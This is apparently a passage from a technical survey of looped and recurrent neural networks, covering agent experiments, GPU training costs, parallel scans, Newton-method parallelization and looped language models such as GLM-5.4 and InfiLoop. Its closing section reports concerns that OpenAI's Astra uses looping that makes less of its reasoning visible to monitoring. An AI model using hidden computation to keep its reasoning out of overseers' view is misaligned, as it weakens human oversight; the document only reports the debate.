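*FlexLoop* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the looped policies from the published code and tested them on longer tasks. In boxpick-exact-4, the agent trains on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and is tested on moving them between diagonally opposite quarters. With five rounds, success fell from 99% in training to 51% on the test. With ten rounds, test success was 66%. On the 4×5 lights-out board, success fell from 73% to about 1% when the starting patterns needed more presses. Ghugare and colleagues had found that the looped network usually handled longer tasks better than the feedforward ones, but these figures show that it doesn't reliably learn a method that works at any length.

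The reproduced policies also worked only when run for about as many rounds as in training. A policy trained with five rounds made mostly useless choices if stopped after two or three. Wang, Chen and colleagues corrected this with further training that made each round's output resemble the next round's, and then let the policy stop as soon as its choice settled. On lights-out, it then used an average of 2.8 rounds and did at least as well as before. On the box tasks, it still used more than four. Training with five rounds may therefore make a good policy easier to learn, even when the policy can make most of its decisions with fewer.

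Ghugare and colleagues also tested when in a task the extra rounds matter. They took successful runs of boxpick-exact-4 and calculated how much expected reward the agent would lose if a one-round policy replaced the five-round policy for a few steps. The loss was greatest in the first half of the run, when a bad move could leave the agent in a position it didn't know how to recover from.

### A deep learner with a shallow agent's data

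A network that computes more might do better because it explores better and so collects more useful data, or because it learns more from the same data. To separate these explanations, Ghugare and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two box tasks. In each pair, an active agent acted and stored its experience, and a passive agent with its own weights learned only from that experience.

When the active agent used one round, it solved few tasks, but a passive agent with five rounds became good at them by learning from the same data. A passive one-round agent that learned from a five-round agent's data did worse than an ordinary one-round agent. Giving the active agent more rounds helped the passive agent only slightly on the training tasks and hurt it slightly on longer ones. So on these tasks, the extra rounds mainly improve what the network can learn from its data.

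Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their robot tasks, with a different result. A deep learner did much better than a shallow one when both were given data from a deep agent, but both did badly with data from a 4-layer agent. The difference is probably due to the tasks. An unskilled agent on a small grid still makes many useful moves by chance, whereas a humanoid that can't walk never collects experience from the far side of a wall.

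### Shared weights and gates

The residual network was as deep as the looped one and had more parameters, so depth alone can't explain why the looped network learned faster. The looped network also uses the same weights in every round and has gates. Ghugare and colleagues tested the gates by putting other blocks into the loop. An LSTM block did slightly better than their own block but took twice as long to run. A looped residual block, which shares its weights across rounds but has no gates, gained much less from extra rounds.

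*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) tested weight sharing in a transformer without LSTM-style gates. It compared a block run up to 16 times with the same block run once and with a stack of 16 separate blocks, using 20 robot tasks with fixed datasets and Boxoban, a collection of Sokoban levels.

| Network | Parameters | Robot tasks, average success | Boxoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block, run once | 0.5 million | 33% | Almost no learning |
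| 16 separate blocks | 8 million | 68.5% | About half the looped network's success |
| One block, up to 16 loops | 0.5 million | 69.7% | Highest |

On the robot tasks, the extra layers doubled average success whether or not they shared weights. On Boxoban, sharing weights roughly doubled success at the same maximum depth. A likely reason is that solving Sokoban involves repeating the same operation, such as extending a path by one square, and a stack of separate blocks has to learn that operation again in every block.

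This network's success also means that LSTM-style gates aren't essential. Its learned coefficients set how much of the old state each loop keeps, but unlike gates, they are the same for every input. Plain residual blocks have no such control, which may be why looping them helped so little.

The loops appear to do useful planning. Limiting the network to 4 or 8 loops substantially reduced its success on Boxoban. In the levels it solved, the network used an average of about 6 loops with one push remaining and more than 10 with 19 remaining. Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to predict the pushes of an optimal solution from the network's activations. The loops improved the immediate decision much more than the distant part of the plan. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, the probes' accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push, but only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth push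 ahead.

### Depth at equal compute

Extra layers and loops usually add computation as well as depth. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different depths to play Sokoban, keeping computation per move roughly constant. They made the shallower networks wider, and trained each design with and without a state that carries over between moves.

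Agents without a carried state did best with many layers. Eight layers worked best at the smallest budget, and performance was still improving at 16 layers at the largest. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that serial depth helps, because the deeper agents did no more computation than the shallow ones. Agents with a carried state did best with only two to four layers, and they scored higher than agents without one at every budget.

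Probes suggest that a two-layer recurrent agent started each level with a less complete plan than a four-layer one, but caught up over the next few moves. Their final scores were almost identical. Recurrence over time can therefore replace depth within a decision if the agent can make a few harmless moves while it finishes its plan. Anokhin and colleagues point out that earlier computation does not help when each step brings a new problem that the agent must solve immediately.

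## Why recurrence is costly to train on GPUs

At every compute budget in the Sokoban tests, agents that carried a state from move to move scored higher than agents that did not. Designers of large models still mostly avoid such a state because nonlinear recurrent networks train slowly on GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips used for most AI training. A modern GPU has about 10,000 cores, and the long chain of small operations in a recurrent network leaves most of them idle. Gonzalez (2026) says in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* that transformers replaced recurrent networks because of this mismatch.

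### One large multiplication or 10,000 small ones

A language model that trains on finished text has every input from the start. A transformer can therefore process 10,000 positions together, using one large multiplication for each weight matrix. An LSTM can't start its 500th update until it has the 499th state, so the GPU has to perform 10,000 small multiplications in order.

For example, an LSTM with a state of 1,024 numbers and inputs of the same size has about 8.4 million weights, and one update takes about 17 million arithmetic operations. A GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second can do this arithmetic in 0.17 microseconds, but it also needs time to start each computation and fetch the data. If an update takes 10 microseconds, the GPU spends less than 2% of its time on arithmetic. The 10,000 updates then take 100 milliseconds, of which only 1.7 milliseconds are arithmetic.

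Training many sequences in parallel reduces the time the GPU sits idle. With 60 sequences, each update involves about 10 microseconds of arithmetic, enough to keep this GPU reasonably busy. But the 10,000 updates must still run one after another, and adding GPUs doesn't reduce that number.

Backpropagation through time then goes through the updates in reverse to find out how much each state contributed to the loss:

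gₜ₋₁ = Jₜᵀgₜ + dₜ₋₁.

Here gₜ measures how the loss responds to small changes in the state hₜ. The Jacobian Jₜ is a table of how each number in hₜ responds to each number in hₜ₋₁, and dₜ₋₁ is the effect of hₜ₋₁ on the loss at time step t−1. The forward and backward passes together form a chain of 20,000 steps.

The GPU also has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. For the LSTM above, these are about six lists of 1,024 numbers per update, or 12 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. That adds up to 123 megabytes for one sequence of 10,000 updates and 63 gigabytes for 512 sequences. Transformers have to store intermediate results too, but an LSTM depends more on large batches to keep the GPU busy, and the longer the sequences, the fewer fit in memory at once.

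Amdahl's law, a standard rule of parallel computing, sets a limit on what more processors can do. If a share s of a program's running time on one processor is strictly serial, N processors make the program faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

With 10,000 processors and a serial share of 5%, the program runs only 20 times as fast as on one processor. Reducing the serial share to 1% raises this to 99 times. Looping slows training less than recurrence over time does, because all positions in a sequence can go through each loop together.

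### Twenty minutes per update

With 1,024 frames per sequence, Keiblinger's model took 20 minutes per weight update. At that rate, 4,000 updates take about 56 days. With 100,000 frames per sequence, the length he expects planning to require, each update would take about 33 hours, and 4,000 updates would take about 15 years.

He attributes the slowness to a poor fit with current hardware. The work is serial and consists of many small operations, much of the time is spent moving data, and the GPU often has to wait for the CPU. But his count of the arithmetic operations suggests that recurrence over time is a minor part of the computation.

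He writes that the recurrent layers, which run across frames, account for about 6% of the forward arithmetic, and his table gives the 7% mentioned earlier. But the table counts the transformer that reads the frames for only one frame per sequence, while it counts the recurrent layers for all 1,024. Counting 1,024 frames for both reduces the recurrent share to about 0.007%. If the recurrent layers ran on a single processor, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up from 10,000 processors to 17-fold with a 6% share and about 5,900-fold with a 0.007% share.

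By the same counting rules, reading 1,024 frames in each of 512 sequences takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. To save memory, Keiblinger discards the frame reader's intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass, which adds a second forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the total is about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. Hardware that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 18 minutes for this. The recurrence across frames has only 1,024 time steps, so even at a millisecond per step in each direction it would take about two seconds. Keiblinger doesn't give the number of GPUs, so the exact split between frame reading and recurrence is uncertain.

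The frame reader contains a longer chain, because its own LSTM goes through 1,920 positions to produce each embedding. Keiblinger handles one frame at a time during the backward pass, again to save memory, so the 1,024 chains run one after another. Recomputing the embeddings takes about 2 million LSTM steps, and sending the gradients back takes about 2 million more. At 50 microseconds per step, that would take more than three minutes. The chains don't depend on one another, so a machine with more memory could run many of them at once.

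Most of the 56 days therefore probably went to reading 7,680 characters per frame with full attention. A model with attention across frames would have to read the same frames. Keiblinger trained such a version, but he compares the two by training steps rather than running time, so his results don't show how much time the recurrence added.

He also thinks slow updates to a small model would make it practical to train over the internet, because machines would need to exchange results only about once every 20 minutes.

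### Merging linear steps in pairs

When the update is linear, a parallel scan shortens the chain. Take a state that is a single number and follows the rule hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ. Two steps in a row give

h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

The result has the same form as a single step, with a₂a₁ in place of a and a₂b₁ + b₂ in place of b. Two steps therefore merge into one, merged steps can merge again, and the grouping doesn't change the final value.

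Suppose h₀ = 1 and the four steps (a, b) are (2, 1), (3, −4), (−1, 2) and (2, 7). Computed in order, the states are 3, 5, −3 and 1. The scan needs two rounds:

| Round | Steps merged | a | b | State after the last of these steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 6 | −1 | 6 × 1 − 1 = 5 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | −2 | 11 | −2 × 5 + 11 = 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 and 3 | −6 | 3 | −6 × 1 + 3 = −3 |
| 2 | 1–2 and 3–4 | −12 | 13 | −12 × 1 + 13 = 1 |

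Getting a number from the second row requires the state after step 2, but merging steps 3 and 4 doesn't, so both merges in the first round can run at the same time.

Gonzalez describes a version that avoids repeated work. It merges larger and larger groups until one group covers the whole sequence, then fills in the states it skipped. For 10,000 steps this takes about 28 rounds. Harold Stone developed the method in 1973 for the ILLIAC IV, a computer designed to have 256 processors.

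The scan takes much more arithmetic when the state is a long list of numbers, because the multiplier aₜ is then a matrix and merging two steps means multiplying two matrices. With 1,024 numbers in the state, one merge takes about a thousand times as much arithmetic as an ordinary step. Mamba avoids this by using diagonal matrices, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and doesn't affect the others.

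A scan doesn't work for an LSTM's forward pass, because two successive LSTM updates can't be merged into one LSTM update with different weights. Mathematically, the updates can still be grouped in any way, but Gonzalez points out that the merged function has no compact description. Storing the combined effect of 1,000 updates generally means storing all 1,000.

In the backward pass, by contrast, the forward pass has already produced the states, so every Jacobian Jₜ is a fixed matrix and the equation for gₜ₋₁ is linear in gₜ. A scan can therefore compute all the gradients in about log n rounds, even for an LSTM. Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, note that this works even when the forward pass ran one step at a time. Keiblinger's argument that the backward pass needs n steps of its own is therefore wrong if the states are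 already available. Large states are still a problem because the scan has to multiply full Jacobians.

### What a linear state gives up

Diagonal matrices reduce the computation the scan needs, but they also limit what a model can track. When the matrices are diagonal, merging n steps only requires multiplying n ordinary numbers for each entry of the state, which constant-depth circuits can do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this to prove that Mamba and its forerunner S4 stay within TC0, so they probably can't solve the five-cups problem at every length.

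They also trained networks to track five objects through a sequence of rearrangements. A one-layer nonlinear recurrent network learned the task at every length they tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The results were similar on an easier task that constant-depth circuits can solve, so part of the difficulty may be in learning the solution.

Merrill and colleagues then let each input determine a full matrix, and a linear model with one layer learned the task too. A scan can still merge these matrices, but this takes the large amount of computation described above. Researchers have since looked for matrices that need little computation and still allow exact tracking.

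One remedy is to allow negative multipliers. A model can then track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even by starting its state at 1 and changing the sign whenever a one arrives. Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink the state but never change its sign. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) widened the range to between −1 and 1. This raised the model's accuracy from chance to perfect when it was trained on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested on sequences of up to 256.

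DeltaNet can do more because its matrices aren't diagonal. At each step, it multiplies the state by

A = I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, k is a list of numbers that depends on the input, and β lies between 0 and 1. If k has length 1, the multiplication scales the part of the state that points along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. Letting β rise to 2 makes a reflection possible. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2,

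A = [[0, 1], [1, 0]],

which swaps the two numbers in the state, much as someone might swap two cups.

Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so a model that applies four such matrices per step can do it in one step. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network with enough of these matrices per step can simulate any finite automaton. RWKV-7, another linear design, uses a related matrix that combines a separate multiplier for each number with a correction like DeltaNet's.

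The wider range didn't harm ordinary training. Grazzi and colleagues trained modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and these predicted text about as well as the originals. The modified DeltaNet was better at predicting code and mathematics.

These models regain the ability to track systems with few states exactly and remain easy to parallelize, but they still cannot solve inherently serial problems.

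### Solving all the steps at once

A nonlinear recurrence can also run in parallel if the computer guesses every state at the start and then corrects all the guesses together. Lim and colleagues call their version of this method DEER. It works like this:

1. Guess all the states, for example by computing each one as if the previous state were zero.
2. At every time step in parallel, apply the network to the guessed previous state and calculate how the result would respond to a small change in that state.
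3. Use these responses to replace each nonlinear update with a linear approximation. The approximations form a linear recurrence, which a scan can solve.
4. Treat the solution as the new guess and repeat until the states stop changing.

This is Newton's method, the standard way to solve nonlinear equations, applied to the whole sequence. Take the recurrence hₜ = 1 + hₜ₋₁²/4 with h₀ = 0:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
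|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3750 | 1.4375 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4834 |
| Correct states | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4835 |

Each round makes at least one more state exact, starting with the first, so n rounds are always enough for n states. But n rounds would take longer than running the network normally, so the method saves time only if a few rounds bring all the states close to their correct values.

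DEER's speedup shrinks as the state grows. For a GRU with one hidden unit and a sequence of a million steps, it took 15 milliseconds instead of 8.7 seconds, more than 500 times as fast. With 64 units, it was only about 25% faster. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of units, and its arithmetic with the cube. On a real task with sequences of 17,984 measurements, Lim and colleagues used it to cut training from more than a day to about an hour.

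Later methods need less memory for the matrices. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) keeps only the diagonal of each Jacobian, though this can take more rounds. It also adds a way to limit the size of each correction, so that a bad guess doesn't make the next one worse.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) changed the network instead of the solver. In *ParaRNN*, they redesigned the GRU and the LSTM so that each number in the state depends on its own previous value but not on its neighbours'. This makes the Jacobians diagonal, or nearly so, without approximation. Separate layers then mix the numbers. The researchers trained networks with up to 7 billion parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with that of transformers.

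| Model | Time per training step, 400 million parameters | Time per training step, 7 billion | Perplexity, 400 million | Perplexity, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81 ms | 520 ms | 17.0 | 9.55 |
| Parallel GRU | 96 ms | 613 ms | 18.6 | 9.19 |
| Parallel LSTM | 116 ms | 715 ms | 18.4 | 9.16 |

At the larger size, the GRU took 18% longer per step than the transformer and the LSTM took 38% longer, but both predicted text slightly better than the transformer. Mamba-2, whose state update is linear, had the lowest perplexity at both sizes. But on the odd-or-even task, one-layer versions of the GRU and LSTM, which are nonlinear, were always right, while Mamba-2 and the transformer were close to chance.

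Danieli and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 665 times over a simple sequential program, but a carefully written sequential program can be much faster than that baseline. Newton's method could in principle parallelize the nonlinear state updates of the model in *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), but all the paper's experiments ran the updates in order with optimized code.

### When a few rounds are enough

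Newton's method needed only three rounds for the Apple networks, at both the start and the end of training. Danieli and colleagues had limited the size of the weights that act on the state, and they warn that other networks may need more rounds.

The number of rounds depends on whether small disturbances to the state grow or shrink. After t steps, a disturbance is roughly e^(λt) times its original size, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Over 1,000 steps, it shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size if λ = −0.01 and grows about 22,000-fold if λ = +0.01. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) proved that when λ is sufficiently negative, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. When λ is positive, errors in early guesses spread to all later states, and the method becomes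 too slow to be useful.

In their experiments, Newton's method needed all 30,000 rounds for 30,000 steps of the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of the weather. It needed only three for a related system that estimates the Lorenz system's state from partial measurements and keeps correcting itself. In tests of recurrent networks on a GPU, the parallel method was about ten times faster than running the steps in order when disturbances died out, and about ten times slower when they grew.

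A network in which disturbances die out can still store information. A light switch returns to "on" or "off" after a slight touch, but it stores one bit until someone flips it. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Newton's method also worked well on a system that moves between two stable regions, even though small disturbances grow as it crosses between them.

Fast convergence complicates the case for serial depth. If three rounds reproduce a network's states almost exactly, then three linear scans with nonlinear operations in between perform the same computation. For 2,048 tokens, the scans take a few dozen parallel steps in total, so the Apple networks can't have needed 2,048 dependent updates. A network that did need them would require many more rounds, and the parallel method would lose its advantage. These solvers therefore make nonlinear recurrence practical mainly for networks that depend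 least on long serial chains. Such networks can still be useful, as the results on the odd-or-even task show.

### Replaying episodes

Reinforcement learning changes the comparison because acting is serial for every architecture. An agent can't process its next observation until it has acted, and a language model can't process its next token until it has generated it. A recurrent network even has an advantage here, because each step takes the same time however long the episode has lasted, while a transformer's attention has to cover a growing history.

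Recurrence becomes a disadvantage after the episode, when the agent learns from it. Many algorithms recompute the probability of each recorded action with the current weights and compare it with the probability when the agent acted. A transformer can do this for the whole episode in one parallel pass, because all the observations and actions are on record. An LSTM has to recompute its states in order from the first observation, because the states it computed while acting came from older weights. Linear recurrent networks can compute their states in parallel with a scan, and some nonlinear ones can do so with Newton's method.

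The model in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* is designed to replay the full history after every change to the weights, rebuilding the recurrent state and the stored attention data for all earlier tokens before it scores an action. Half of each pass can run in parallel over known tokens, but the other half, 48 layers in the proposed configuration, has to run token by token. If each layer took 20 microseconds per token, replaying 100,000 tokens would take about 96 seconds, not counting the backward pass.

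This penalty is smaller than in training on finished text, where a recurrent network can be hundreds of times slower than a transformer because the transformer has no serial phase. In reinforcement learning, the agent takes at least as long to produce an episode as to replay it once. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, collecting an episode and learning from it once takes at most about four times as long as collecting it alone. The increase is negligible when the environment is slow. If a small LSTM takes 10 microseconds per update and a robot acts 20 times a second, collecting 10,000 steps takes more than eight minutes, and replaying them takes a tenth of a second.

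### Stale states and truncated gradients

Agents that store a lot of old experience often cut each episode into short segments and save the hidden state at the start of each one, rather than replaying whole episodes. A GPU can then process the segments in parallel during training. For example, an episode of 10,000 steps can be split into 625 separate chains of 16 steps each.

The saved states go stale as the weights change. For example, a one-number state that follows hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + 1 settles at 10. If training raises the multiplier to 0.92, the same history should now lead to 12.5, but the saved state is still 10. A common remedy, called burn-in, is to run the current network over some earlier observations before the part of the segment it learns from. After 20 burn-in steps, the error here falls from 2.5 to about 0.5. A network with a longer memory would need more steps to shrink the error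 as much, and burn-in can't restore a fact that appeared before the first observation it covers.

Splitting an episode into segments also stops gradients at the segment boundaries. If the agent sees a password at step 1 and needs it at step 5,000, no gradient runs from the later success back to the step where it should have stored the password. OpenAI Five trained with segments of 16 time steps and relied on its value function to carry information about distant rewards.

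A short segment loses more of the gradient when the network has a longer memory. If an influence on the state keeps 90% of its strength at each step, a gradient that covers 16 steps includes 81% of the past's total influence. If it keeps 99.9%, the gradient includes only 1.6%. So burn-in and short segments both work best for agents that forget quickly, but the agents with the most reason to use recurrence over time need long replays.

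Faster hardware could shorten those replays. The time a single chain takes depends on the delay per update, which comes more from starting operations and moving data than from the number of cores. Running many updates in one program, without returning control to the main processor, removes some of this delay, and a chip that keeps the weights in memory next to its arithmetic units removes more. If an update took 1 microsecond instead of 10, a chain of 10,000 updates would take 0.01 seconds instead of 0.1. Keiblinger's model would gain little from this unless its frame reader also ran faster, because most of its arithmetic is already parallel.

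## Language models that loop their layers

Looping gives a transformer more serial depth without the long serial replays that recurrence over time requires. The designer chooses how many times a group of layers runs, and each run processes all positions in the text at once, so training stays parallel. The drawback is that depth doesn't grow with the length of the text, as it does with recurrence over time. A 30-layer model that runs its layers twice is 60 layers deep whether it reads ten tokens or 10,000.

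### What a second run costs

If x is the encoded input and f is the group of looped layers, the model starts from a state h₀ and computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, x)

for t = 1, 2 and so on up to the number of loops. Here t counts loops, not positions in the text. Every position has its own state, and attention inside f lets it read from other positions in every loop. Some designs give f the input again each time, while others pass on only the state.

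In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) explains the resources that looping requires, using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small language model from July 2026 that anyone can download. The model has 22 layers and runs all of them twice. The table compares it with two ordinary designs and leaves out the embedding and output layers, which hold about a quarter of the model's 3 billion parameters.

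| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Computation per token | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention cache | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Longest path, in layers | 22 | 44 | 44 |

The attention cache holds data about earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute that data for each new token. The second run through the layers needs its own entries because the states have changed by then. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two runs, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse.

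Looping therefore reduces the memory needed for weights but doesn't save time. The second run can't start until the first has finished, so each token takes about as long as it would in a 44-layer model. Training also sends gradients back through all 44 layer runs, though it adjusts only half as many weights.

### How many loops

The idea dates from 2018, when the Universal Transformer reused the same weights at every level of depth. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that looped 32 times on average and could use 64 loops after training. ByteDance's Ouro, from the same year, used four loops. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. These counts come from the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. An AI model drafted the post's survey of the field, so some details may be wrong.

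Loop counts have fallen as models have grown, probably because the extra computation brings diminishing returns. In one experiment in the survey, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the total depth, so each further gain of the same size took twice as much computation. Other researchers had generally found that, for the same amount of computation, extra parameters helped more than extra loops. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved predictions, but too little to justify the extra computation.

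A model can also benefit from running more loops than it was trained with, up to a point. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) tests this on Sudoku with looped diffusion models, which fill in the grid over several rounds. With five rounds, a model trained with two loops produced valid grids 83.2% of the time. Running it with three loops raised this to 91.6%, close to the 92.4% of a model trained with three. Running far more loops than in training eventually made the results worse, and running a model trained with five loops for only one made them much worse. The early loops of such a model prepare a state for the later ones, so stopping early leaves the result unfinished.

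The number of runs can also vary from token to token. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, a small learned component sets the number for each token. This saves computation on easy tokens, but the designer's chosen maximum still limits the depth of the longest path.

### Puzzle solvers with thousands of layers

The deepest looped models are tiny. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters, and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has 7 million. Both solve puzzles by repeatedly revising a whole answer grid. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) improved on TRM with InfiLoop, a model of the same size, in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*.

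Their main test is Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard 9-by-9 puzzles. They trained the model on 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 variants with the digits swapped or the grid turned, and tested it on new puzzles. The looped block has only two layers. During training it runs 252 times, or 504 layers in total, but the gradient passes back only through the last seven of every 21 runs, which saves memory. After training, they ran the model for up to 24,960 layers.

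| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| FPRM | 7 million | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% | 6.2% |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

The ARC-AGI tests ask a model to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. FPRM is a rival design that steadies the loop by damping each update. Some larger looped models did better than InfiLoop on the mazes and both ARC tests. Li, Muhtar and colleagues also list language models that solved no Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these date from 2025 and, unlike the tiny models, hadn't trained on this kind of puzzle.

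In a separate test of how accuracy changes with depth, InfiLoop solved 86.5% of a sample of Sudoku puzzles with 936 layers, 90.9% with 1,872, 92.4% with 3,744 and 92.74% with 24,960. Its accuracy keeps improving beyond 20,000 layers, but only slightly, as the last 21,000 layers raised the share solved by about one puzzle in 300. Most of these puzzles evidently don't need thousands of loops, at least with the method this model has learned.

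InfiLoop's lead over TRM was widest on puzzles with many empty cells, which tend to be the hardest. The next table shows the share of puzzles each model solved when both ran at a depth of 1,872 layers.

| Empty cells | InfiLoop | FPRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| 55 | 93.4% | 90.3% | 84.2% |
| 60 | 59.5% | 56.5% | 36.0% |

### Why extra loops can undo a correct answer

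More loops can also make a model worse. When Li, Muhtar and colleagues ran a TRM for longer, its accuracy peaked at 62.2% with 468 layers and fell to 58.1% with 1,872. They call this "latent overthinking". After solving a puzzle, the model almost stopped changing its state, but within a few updates the changes grew again. After 36 more updates, it had wrong answers for 19.7% of the puzzles it had solved.

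They blame the rule hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, x), which replaces the whole state every time. A good intermediate result survives only if the next run happens to copy it, and one bad run can destroy it. InfiLoop treats the output of each run as a proposal, zₜ, and moves only part of the way towards it:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁), where γₜ = eₜ / (βDₜ₋₁ + eₜ).

The weight eₜ depends on a learned score for the proposal. D is a running total of the weights. At each step, the model multiplies the old total by β and adds the new weight: Dₜ = βDₜ₋₁ + eₜ. In the trained model, β is 0.44. If every proposal has a weight of 1, D settles at about 1.79 and γ at 0.56, so the state moves 56% of the way to each proposal. A proposal with half the usual weight then moves it 39% of the way, and one with ten times the usual weight moves it 93%. The model stores only one extra list of numbers and one total per position, however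 many loops it runs.

The trained model uses this roughly as hoped. While the model was still searching, γ averaged about 0.40. It jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed a puzzle, then fell to 0.56. The scoring component received no information about which grids were correct, but its median scores gave a fully correct grid about 90 times the weight of one with 20 wrong cells. Every puzzle that InfiLoop had solved was still solved 36 updates later.

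Li, Muhtar and colleagues also disturbed the states slightly, by as little as one part in 10,000. The disturbance grew as large as the state itself within 12 updates in TRM, but stayed small in InfiLoop. Whether disturbances grow or stay small also determines whether Newton's method can run a recurrent network in parallel. It matters here for a similar reason, because a long chain of updates is useful only if later updates preserve the early results.

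The scoring matters less than the damping. Removing the score lowered accuracy by six to seven percentage points. FPRM reached 91.63% with 24,960 layers, about one point behind InfiLoop. A model can also avoid overthinking without these changes. In the depth test, a TRM trained with its designers' original recipe reached 83.65% at 24,960 layers, far above the 62.2% peak of another TRM, apparently a different version.

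### GLM-5.4 runs its middle layers twice

On 23 November 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a looped language model with 750 billion parameters. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes a design in which the first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice and the last 24 run once. The loop lengthens the path through the model from 78 layers to 106, an increase of 36%.

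According to Z.ai, looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones with the same training budget. Z.ai therefore took a finished model, GLM-5, and trained it further with the loop. At first the states grew larger with each run through the looped layers, and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had trained on. Z.ai added a gate that sets how much of each update to keep, for every token and every run. InfiLoop's remedy is similar, but Z.ai's trained gate behaves differently. It limits the changes made in the first run and lets the second make its full update.

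Z.ai also found a way to save cache memory. The second run reuses the entries that the first run selected, and adds its own entries for only the latest 128 tokens. The extra loop therefore uses very little extra memory, even with a million tokens of text.

The only controlled results come from a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Z.ai compared versions of it with and without the loop, and both versions reasoned in writing before answering.

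| Benchmark | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

The looped version used about 10% more training compute, so the loop may not explain all of the improvement. But scores rose on every test, and rose most in mathematics and science, where one would expect extra steps to help more than on general knowledge.

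Z.ai claims GLM-5.4 has "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models", but published no benchmark scores with the announcement. In its documentation, Z.ai reports only that GLM-5.4 beat its predecessor in 51.1% of comparisons, tied in 25.7% and lost in 23.1%, without describing the tasks or the judging. As of 27 November, Z.ai hadn't released the weights, so outsiders couldn't test the effect of the loop.

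### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's upcoming flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI released the model two days later.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't mention loops, but according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, he and several colleagues also said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the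 model's reasoning legible. This implies that Astra loops to some extent.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert the statement into a loop count. The blog post on Astra's architecture offers a guess of three or four loops over a fairly shallow stack. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) reports that frontier models have stayed at around 100 layers since GPT-3. If GPT-4 was typical, Astra runs at most about 200 layers per token, less than 1% of the depth at which Li, Muhtar and colleagues tested InfiLoop.

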